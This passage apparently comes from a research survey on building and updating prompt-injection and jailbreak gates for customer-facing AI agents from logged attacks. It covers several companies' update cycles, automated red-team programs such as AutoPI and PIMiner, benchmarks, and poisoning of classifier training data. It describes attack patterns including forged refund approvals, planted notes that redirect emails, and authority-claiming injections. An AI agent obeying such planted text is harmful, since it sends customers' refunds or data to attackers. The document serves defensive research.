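If live traffic resembled the training data, about 1% of it, or 10,000 messages in a million, would exceed the cut-off. That is too many for people to read, so SESG groups similar messages and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 messages. Staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

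The minimum group size of 30 would be a serious weakness against prompt injection. The bunq attack needed only one payment description, and the shop found only ten forged approvals. Either attack could succeed for months without forming a group that large.

#### Generating harmful and harmless pairs

A language model uses examples of a new jailbreak technique to write a set of form-changing operators, which are rules for rewriting a message in the new style. For requests disguised in classical Chinese, one operator changes modern wording into archaic wording, and another replaces explicit terms with allusions. SESG applies combinations of these operators to plainly worded seed messages from a store of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Each new message keeps its seed's label, harmful or harmless.

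Harmless seeds also need to be rewritten in the same style, because if every classical-Chinese example were harmful, the gate could learn to block classical Chinese. Between 20% and 30% of the harmless examples are also designed to resemble harmful ones.

New kinds of harmful content need a different method because they take an ordinary form. Language models imitate the 30 or more examples, and every harmless example covers the same subject as a harmful one. A request for a betting strategy might be paired with a question about how to discourage gambling, so the gate has to learn to distinguish requests by purpose rather than topic.

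Each update starts with about 4,000 messages, half of them harmful. SESG checks each label against criteria written for the particular threat and returns faulty messages for repair.

#### Concentrating on the current gate's mistakes

SESG runs each new message through the current gate eight times. It counts a message as hard if the gate makes any mistake or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. It keeps all the hard messages and only some of the easy ones.

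The current gate's mistakes usually fall mostly on one label, harmful or harmless. On gambling, it caught only 42.6% of harmful messages, so most of the hard examples were harmful. Training on those alone could make the next version too quick to block. SESG compensates by keeping relatively more easy messages with the label the gate already handles well. For that label, it adds one easy message for every two hard ones, and for the other label, one for every four.

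For the gambling update, the published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful messages and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG would then have added about 380 easy harmful messages and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740. The table shows how the choice of training data affected the result.

| Training data for the gambling update | Messages used | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
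|---|---|---|---|
| None (original gate) | – | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| All messages | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard messages only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Rebalanced the wrong way | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| SESG's rebalancing | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

SESG's method did only slightly better than training on all the messages, and the two were about equal on role-play jailbreaks. Its main benefit is therefore a smaller training set, which matters because each update trains a new model on the data from every earlier update as well. The results for hard messages alone are a warning against retraining a gate only on the attacks it missed.

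#### Deploying or trying again

SESG scores each new version with F1, which combines recall and precision. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. The score decides what happens next:

- **Below 90 on the new threat:** SESG generates new data and trains again.
- **At least 95, with no earlier threat's score down by more than 5 points:** the new version can go live.
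- **Anything else:** the model gets an extra stage of training that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms, followed by another test.

If a second attempt at generating data also fails, staff take over. The rule protects old defences as well as adding new ones, since a gate that started blocking gambling but stopped blocking an earlier jailbreak would not qualify.

#### Results

Between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed an update, and SESG closed 14 of them. It did not close an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate its examples are weak in such languages. Before SESG, Sangfor's staff could handle at most three or four threats a month.

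An update took about 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, or about 24 hours with the extra training. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues give F1 scores for six of the threats.

| Threat | Original gate | After its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
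| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Jailbreaks in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Customers would most notice the drop in false alarms on role-play messages, which the role-play score does not show. The original gate already caught 97.4% of role-play attacks, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play messages. The update cut that false-alarm rate to 1.7%.

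Later updates barely affected the results of earlier ones, and scores on six general safety benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points overall. The gate's scores on published versions of the three jailbreak techniques also rose, from 71–82 before the updates to 92–97 after them, so what it learned applied beyond Sangfor's own customers.

These are strong results, but "closed" means only that the new version passed Sangfor's tests, and attackers may still succeed. Sangfor also sells the gate and took the main test sets from its own traffic.

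Pairing harmful and harmless messages should carry over well to prompt injection. The labelling is harder to transfer, because staff would need the shop's records to tell a forged approval from a real one.

Sangfor also requires staff to confirm each threat before an update begins, partly to stop attackers from corrupting the training data. A customer-facing agent needs the same protection because anyone can send it messages in the hope that they will be used to update the gate.

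### Uber's update cycle

Uber mainly updates its gate by editing the allowlist, so most changes don't require retraining a model. Pal and colleagues describe these steps:

1. **Splitting the examples.** Uber divides logged examples into a discovery set, which it uses to find improvements, and validation sets, which it saves for testing them.
2. **Drafting a change.** A program groups the mistakes in the discovery set and suggests edits to a copy of the list. It can't change labels, approve its own suggestions or alter the live version.
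3. **Testing the draft.** The new list has to meet fixed standards on three validation sets: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult cases, and samples of live traffic.
4. **Human approval.** An independent reviewer has to approve every change before it can take effect.
5. **Shadow mode.** The new list runs on a sample of live traffic, and staff examine the cases where it disagrees with the current list.
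6. **Limited rollout.** Uber enforces the new list on a small scale first. If something goes wrong, it stops and restores the previous version.

Staff have to read the messages on which the old and new lists disagree, not just count them. If the new list blocks ten messages that the old one allowed, it may have caught ten forged approvals or turned away ten customers with real approvals.

The discovery program is a sensible use of AI because its mistakes have limited consequences. It can suggest a bad rule, but it can't deploy that rule or hide the evidence against it. If it also controlled the labels, it could appear to improve the gate by relabelling the gate's mistakes as correct.

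Because Uber's agents share a blocklist, an attack on one can lead to protection for all. Pal and colleagues don't say how long an update takes or how many logged attacks have led to one. Their paper is a good model for making changes safely, but it doesn't show how much the cycle has reduced successful attacks.

### Cisco's quick rules and slower retraining

Cisco starts looking for attacks before they appear in its customers' logs. Each night its software collects new research papers and security reports, and analysts can add other sources, including Cisco's own research. A scoring formula decides which threats people should examine first:

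priority = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) ÷ 3

*T* is the importance of the attack technique, *M* the importance of the models it affects, *S* the credibility of the source, and *E* how easily attackers can carry out the attack and Cisco can build a defence or training data from it. The result ranges from 0 to 5. A technique rated 5 that affects models rated 4, comes from a source rated 2 and has an ease score of 4 gets (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 3.7.

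The formula helps analysts handle many reports, but it could rank an unusual attack on one company too low. The forged approval might matter little to Cisco's customers in general but a great deal to the shop that paid the refund. A company therefore needs its own logs even if it buys a gate from a supplier with good threat intelligence.

Once an analyst confirms a threat, Cisco often responds first with a pattern rule written in YARA, a format security teams originally used to identify malware. Cisco runs the new rule on its stored prompts and compares the results with those of the previous rules, to find any harmless messages the new rule would block. It then introduces the rule gradually.

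Meanwhile, a separate program applies the new technique to a collection of harmful goals to produce training data for the classifier, including attacks spread over several messages. Swanda and colleagues say that releasing a retrained model takes several days to several weeks, because retraining can change its decisions about messages unrelated to the new attack. Cisco runs the old and new versions side by side so it can move customers over gradually and move them back if necessary.

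The shop could use a pattern rule to block exact copies of the forged note while developers repair the refund tool. Genuine supervisors' emails may use similar wording, so the rule would need to be narrow, and the shop should probably remove it after the repair.

Swanda and colleagues' case for quick rules is reasonable, since a rule is easier to check than a retrained model. However, they report no detection rates or response times, and they do not measure how much harm such rules prevent.

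### Widening a small set of seeds

A company learns little about other ways to fool its agent from ten copies of one forged note. Automated red-team programs therefore produce many variants from a few seed injections. The simplest approach is to give a language model a seed and ask for a new injection. The test campaigns in *VeriGrey* start with one seed for each of the attacker's goals, made by inserting the goal into a standard template, and run the agent up to 100 times.

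A program that only looks for success can end up repeating one trick. AutoPI, by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, tries to find different ways of breaking an agent. It uses a catalogue of 132 ways to build an injection, grouped into 34 techniques such as claiming authority, switching language or imitating a system message. Its fullest search has three stages:

1. **Try the seed.** AutoPI runs an existing injection unchanged.
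2. **Explore the catalogue.** An attacking model writes one injection of each of the 132 kinds.
3. **Refine the failures.** A judge model explains why an injection failed, and the attacking model writes up to three new versions of the same kind.

The search makes up to 529 attempts per scenario and normally stops at the first success. It might start from the forged approval, then try a false error message from the refund system or the same request in French.

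#### Measuring how different the attacks are

Damianakis and Psounis measure diversity mainly by counting how many of the 34 techniques produced at least one successful attack. They also compare the techniques used in each pair of successful attacks, using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (techniques in both attacks ÷ techniques in either attack)

If one attack combines a claim of authority with urgency, and another combines a claim of authority with a false system message, they share one of the three techniques used across both. Their distance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Two attacks that use exactly the same techniques have a distance of 0, even if every word is different.

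The table compares AutoPI with two other programs on the AgentDojo tasks, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. For the success rates, each program could use at most as much computing power as AutoPI's full search. The diversity figures come from the longest runs.

| Program | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 0.75 |
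| AutoPI, refining the seed only | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | Not given |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 0.60 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 0.33 |

Climbing the Hill, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, broke almost twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, but more than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. Climbing the Hill would be better for measuring how easily an agent breaks, while AutoPI's full search would give developers a wider range of weaknesses to repair.

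AutoPI's lead in diversity is smaller than it looks in the table. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successful attacks, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner covered 20.4. The measure also favours AutoPI somewhat because it uses the same catalogue that guides AutoPI's search. On a separate measure of text similarity, AutoPI led in the scenarios that the original seed couldn't break, but PIMiner matched or beat it across all scenarios.

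With newer models, there are fewer successful attacks to compare. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's full search broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and the unchanged seed had already broken 4.

#### Learning from failed attacks

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) also designed PIMiner to record what it learns in a library of attack strategies. Each entry lists the models and tasks the strategy suits, examples that worked, and conditions in which it fails. For each new task, the program picks the most relevant strategies and improves its attack over about ten attempts. It then updates the library, adding a new strategy only if a successful attack doesn't fit an existing one.

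In tests on 30 AgentDojo tasks, PIMiner succeeded 86.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models are now old, but the library is a useful idea for a company that has logged many blocked attacks. For example, testers could use a note that forged approvals fail in the chat but work in attached PDFs to decide where to look next.

#### Testing the variants on a protected agent

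Attacks that beat a model on its own may fail against a complete system. Damianakis and Psounis replayed 351 successful injections after adding one of three defences that limit or control what an agent does. Only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again, though the defences reduced the agent's usefulness by 18 to 32 percentage points. AutoPI did not adapt its attacks to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. The result still supports testing variants against the whole agent before deciding what to repair.

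AutoPI and PIMiner test indirect injection, so a shop would have to adapt them to imitate a dishonest customer. Damianakis and Psounis have not trained a defence on AutoPI's attacks. It is still unclear whether training on its wider range of attacks would produce a better gate than training on a larger number of attacks that resemble each other.

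## Whether defences built from past attacks stop new ones

If the shop trains its gate on the 45 forged approvals it wrote after the $80 refund, the gate will probably catch another forged approval. But next month's attacker may pose as a courier who needs a replacement sent to a new address, and the training is less certain to help against that.

Researchers disagree about how much training a gate on past attacks should help it stop new ones. Some argue that varied examples teach the gate the general form of an attack, such as an unchecked claim of authority. Others argue that a gate mostly learns what its training examples look like, so it will miss attacks that look different. Both sides agree that a gate can catch near-copies, so the value of a study depends on how much its new attacks differ from the training examples.

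### Rapid Response and what followed

Much of the optimism about defences built from past attacks comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They proposed that developers react quickly to each new jailbreak instead of looking for a filter that resists them all. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, and retrained an input gate on the results. The success rate of those strategies fell more than 240-fold.

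They also tested altered versions of the strategies. For example, one strategy disguises a request in code. The gate trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes, and the test used Morse code. Attack success rates on the altered versions fell more than 15-fold. Across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the gate trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it also trained on the imitations.

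This is good evidence that a gate trained on variants learns more than exact wording. However, every test attack used one of the six strategies the gate had trained on, so it was never tested on a new one. Peng and colleagues also assumed that a later check of the model's answers would reveal which jailbreaks had worked. That is reasonable when the answer explains how to make a weapon, but a refund confirmation looks the same whether the approval was real or forged.

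They add that the approach suits attacks that do little harm individually, such as an $80 refund.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted the method in the safeguards for its more capable models. Sangfor's SESG works similarly, and its gains also extended to published versions of techniques it had trained on.

### AgentRedBench: leaving a whole type of attack out of training

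*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) is a harder test that uses prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. Its agents work with 24 business services, including Salesforce and the support systems Zendesk and Intercom. The user is always honest, and the attacker can only plant text in a service, such as in a support ticket or customer note.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to email an account summary to the account's owner, but a planted note says that such summaries now go to a different address. The note doesn't tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions, and real companies do change their addresses, so the attack closely resembles the forged approval.

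An AI model wrote new injections for each of the 215 scenarios, with up to five attempts at each. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Typical attacks would probably succeed less often, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios that had already at least partly fooled another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

#### Public gates and a trained one

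They then trained their own gate, AgentRedGuard, on 660 injected tool results and 3,070 harmless ones. They tested it on 133 injected results from four services left out of the attack training.

| Gate | Attacks caught | Harmless results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 1.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 9.8% | 13.6% |
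| AgentRedGuard | 99.2% | 0% |

The public gates were trained on other kinds of text, and two of them, Llama Guard and WildGuard, are mainly meant to detect harmful content and jailbreaks. The result still matters to a company that installs one of these gates and assumes it covers tool results.

The zero for Prompt Guard 2 partly reflects its cut-off score, which Dingeto and Leeney set at 0.5 for every gate. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) instead set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of harmless tool results, and the same version of Prompt Guard 2 caught about 61% of injections on each of two agent benchmarks. Those injections were more openly worded, so the cut-off can't explain the whole difference. Still, gates are hard to compare unless they all flag the same share of harmless text.

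#### How well the training carried over

| What the attack training left out | Attacks of that kind caught |
|---|---|
| Four business services | 99.2% |
| Malicious links in the agent's reply | 87.0% |
| Changes to the content of a message or record | 88.6% |
| Changes to where the agent sends something | 81.7% |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% |
| Attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% |
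| Attacks that start in one service and act in another | 88.2% |

The three middle rows, on links, content and destinations, are the best published support for the view that defences built from past attacks stop new ones. A gate trained without any redirected emails still caught about four in five such attacks.

The attack types were less different than their names suggest, however. Dingeto and Leeney say that their attacks share "repeated surface signatures", such as references to audit logs and web addresses that sound like compliance departments. A gate that learned to flag audit language would do well on all three types, but real attackers don't have to write that way. The tests with other attacking models partly address this concern, but those models used the same scenarios and the same descriptions of each attack type. Dingeto and Leeney also don't report how many harmless results were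 flagged by the three gates that were each built without one attack type.

#### Repeated and rewritten attacks

Attackers succeed more often when they rewrite a failed message, so a gate that only recognises logged attacks may not be enough. Dingeto and Leeney tested the effect of rewriting on 96 scenarios, with no change to the agent. A single attempt succeeded in 55.2% of them. Sending the same text up to three times raised this to 68.8%, and rewriting it after each failure raised it to 77.1%.

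The extra 8.3 points from rewriting could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to +21. Many rewrites were also minor. In an earlier trial, 27% of the scenarios that needed another attempt produced only a paraphrase.

Rewriting the attacks made far more difference in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied injections that a deployed web-browsing agent had encountered. Replayed unchanged, the injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. After a program revised them using the agent's responses, they succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. Rewriting probably helped less in AgentRedBench largely because the attacker there tailored even its first attempt to the scenario, whereas people had written the web injections for no agent in particular. Replaying logged attacks can therefore badly understate the risk, as the earlier tests with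 adaptive attackers also showed.

### What detectors learn instead of the attack

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of the text. Developers value probes because they reuse computation the model already does. In the standard test, a probe must distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same conversations.

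That test is easy to pass, even without using the text or the model's activity. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier from only seven numbers, which describe how far the conversation has gone and how long the texts are. It scored 0.91 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The injections appeared at predictable moments and made the tool results longer.

They then built harmless examples that removed these clues. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Adding both to the training data made a large difference, as these medians across six models show.

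| Text flagged at the default cut-off | Standard probe | Probe trained with twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions meant for people | 90% | 33% |

Training the probe on better examples clearly reduced false alarms, including in applications that were new to it. The effect on catching attacks in new applications was mixed. With a cut-off carried over from the training applications, the new probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 80%. With a cut-off set using the new application's own traffic, the new probe caught 74% and the standard one 87%.

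A simple filter that read only the text had the same problem as the probes. In familiar applications, it flagged 81% of look-alikes after standard training and 4% after training on the improved data. The shop's gate could likewise learn to distrust long refund conversations if all the logged forgeries come from them. Pairing each forgery with a harmless example from the same point in a similar conversation makes that less likely.

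How a company saves an attack also matters. Liu found that the training data for the detector PIGuard included 53 of the 62 attacks in one test, but as short standalone prompts. When the same attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. A shop that trains a detector only on the forged note from an order record may gain little. It should save the whole record, in the form the gate will receive.

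Liu also found some evidence that defences built from past attacks can stop new ones. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text similar to an agent's inputs, but Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark. It caught 82.2% of attacks on one benchmark and all of them on the other.

### CAITLYN: agents that write new defences

CAITLYN, a system by Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, writes new rules from the attacks it misses. Its fast part checks incoming text with pattern rules and then a language model. When an attack gets through, the slower part works as follows:

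1. **Draft.** A language model receives a summary of the attack and of existing defences, and proposes up to three new rules.
2. **Check.** Ordinary software rejects any rule that misses one of the attack samples or flags more than one of five harmless texts.
3. **Retry.** The model tries again using the reasons for failure, for up to five rounds.
4. **Prune.** A final filter removes rules that are too broad.

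If the system has detected suspicious behaviour but has no sample of the attack, a new rule must first run in shadow mode without raising a false alarm.

#### Success within a family, little beyond it

Liang and colleagues tested CAITLYN on 200 new attacks in nine families, such as a false status update or a search result pointing to an attacker's copy of a website. Before learning, it let through 77.0% to 79.5% of the attacks on three agents, about the same as with no defence. After it learned from the attacks it had missed among 100 of the cases, it let through 38.5% to 39.5%.

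The results behind that average varied widely by attack family. Attack success rates fell to between 0% and 4% in three families but stayed between 83% and 100% in four others. Attacks in the remaining two families had never fooled any of the agents. The 200 test cases include the 100 available for learning. Even so, the rules blocked nearly every attack in the first three families, including those held back from learning, so they did more than match individual messages.

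Each learned rule matched only a single line of a certain length that contained a particular kind of computer command. Attacks that didn't fit this pattern still got through, as the sceptics would predict.

A second experiment presented the attack families one at a time, as a company would encounter them. Detection of held-back attacks rose from 16% to 30%, while false blocks stayed at 1.6%. The gains came from two small families, with 4 and 10 held-back attacks. The family with 10 was one of the two that had never fooled an agent, so most of the improvement was against attacks that were already failing.

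#### False blocks, cost and attackers who read the rules

CAITLYN blocked no harmless tasks on AgentDojo, but it blocked 12.9% to 19.4% of them on ASPI, a benchmark whose harmless conversations resemble attacks. Those errors came from the original defences, not the new rules. A support agent could face the same problem, since customers often quote instructions or mention approvals.

The main experiment took 77 attempts at writing rules and about 2.18 million tokens. Eighteen attempts produced 24 rules, and only four survived the final filter, or roughly 545,000 tokens per surviving rule. A high rejection rate is reasonable, because a bad rule would block customers every day.

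Liang and colleagues also gave an attacking model the text of the four rules and up to five tries per attack. The model got 38 of 113 previously blocked attacks past the rules. Rewriting could not help with another 50, because they had to keep a target that the rules recognised, so the model succeeded on 38 of the remaining 63. One more update to the rules caught all 38, and false blocks rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. But that update was based on the same 38 attacks, and the researchers did not let the model try again against the updated rules.

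### Four ways that logs mislead

#### Missed attacks are absent

A gate trained on its own log learns most about attacks it could already catch. This happens even in a careful project such as *BrowseSafe++*. For its web injections, Chen and colleagues collected about 1.15 million candidate pages, but only pages that an existing classifier or a list of patterns had picked out, so an attack that neither recognised could not enter the collection.

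The remedy is to add the attacks that reviewers find in random samples of unflagged conversations.

#### One persistent attacker can dominate

Many records in a dataset can amount to one attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published set of jailbreaks that make the same harmful request and differ mainly in the text added to the end. The study replaced that request with 850 different ones to test whether detectors recognised more than that one request.

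Suppose a shop logs 500 attacks, 400 of them from one customer. A gate that catches all of that customer's attacks and no others catches 80% of the attacks in the log. If the shop keeps at most 10 attacks from each source, and no other source exceeds that limit, the same gate catches 10 of 110, or 9%. The shop should limit each source, as Uber does, and also group attacks by details such as the destination card, because one person can open several accounts.

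#### Attackers can plant examples

Sangfor has staff confirm each threat, partly to keep attackers from corrupting its training data. Huang and colleagues found that corrupting 1% of a jailbreak classifier's training data could make it block nearly all harmless messages of a chosen kind, or miss most attacks with a chosen feature.

People should confirm the logged attacks and check a sample of the variants that software generates from them. In CAITLYN's optional sharing service, examples and rules from other users must pass automated tests and an expert's review before anyone else receives them. Human reviewers can still miss a careful forgery, so the shop should also test each new gate on a fixed set of genuine messages covering every common type of request. A sudden rise in false blocks for one type could mean that a forgery got through.

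#### Test cases leak into training

The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on the BIPIA benchmark and 2.1% on AgentDojo, while flagging 1% of harmless texts in each case. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have been badly misled about how well it catches other attacks.

Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. When training and test examples came from the same collections, one classifier scored an almost perfect 0.996. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the score fell to 0.912. The classifier had partly learned to recognise which collection a text came from.

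A company can do the equivalent with its own logs by keeping whole campaigns together, as Uber does, and testing only on campaigns that began after the training data ends. Splitting by date alone isn't enough, because old attacks can circulate for a year or more, as many of the web injections did.

### A test that would settle the question

A fair test would compare a gate that learns from logs with one that doesn't, on attacks that neither has met. A company or a gate supplier could run it like this:

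1. **Freeze.** On 1 January, save the current gate and make a copy.
2. **Update.** Until the end of March, improve only the copy, using logged attacks and the usual process.
3. **Match.** Set both cut-offs on recent genuine messages so that each gate blocks the same share, such as 0.5%.
4. **Collect.** From April to June, gather attacks from flagged messages, random samples of unflagged conversations and customer reports. Group them into campaigns and remove any that began before April.
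5. **Compare.** Score every remaining attack with both gates, and count campaigns caught instead of messages.

Step 3 prevents the updated gate from scoring better just by blocking more messages of every kind. The updated gate also needs checking on genuine messages from April to June, since customers' questions change. Parts of this procedure are already common. *Confidently Wrong* describes an evaluation that fixes a low false-positive rate, removes duplicates and leaves out whole collections. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) sets every cut-off before its main tests, but none of its detectors learns from new attacks during testing, so it can't measure the benefit of updating.

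The choice of which gate to enforce could bias the result. If the company enforces only the frozen gate, attackers will adapt to it and the attacks that succeed will be ones it missed, which would make the updated gate look better than it is. The company could avoid this by assigning customers to the two gates at random and recording both gates' decisions on every message. It also needs firm limits on refunds and account changes during the test, because some attacks will get through.

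To help explain a positive result, the company could retrain a third gate on the same number of attacks from public collections, with the same cut-off rule. If this gate did as well as the one trained on logs, the benefit would come from additional training in general, and the company could avoid the risks of learning from customers' messages.

The number of new campaigns matters more than the number of messages. Suppose 100 campaigns appear, and the updated gate catches 18 that the frozen gate misses, while the frozen gate catches 6 that the updated gate misses. If the gates were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. With 20 campaigns and a split of 4 to 1, the probability is about 38%. Few shops see 100 new campaigns in three months, so a supplier that serves many companies is better placed to run the test.

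No published study seems to have tested this for a customer-facing agent. CAITLYN's experiment, which introduces one attack family at a time, comes closest because it compares frozen and updated defences at equal false-block rates. But its researchers wrote the attacks and chose their order, and they tested each update on the same family it was built from. The *BrowseSafe++* collection could support a better test for web agents because it contains 32,187 real injected pages that the browsing agent encountered over more than a year, and Chen and colleagues recorded when it encountered each one.
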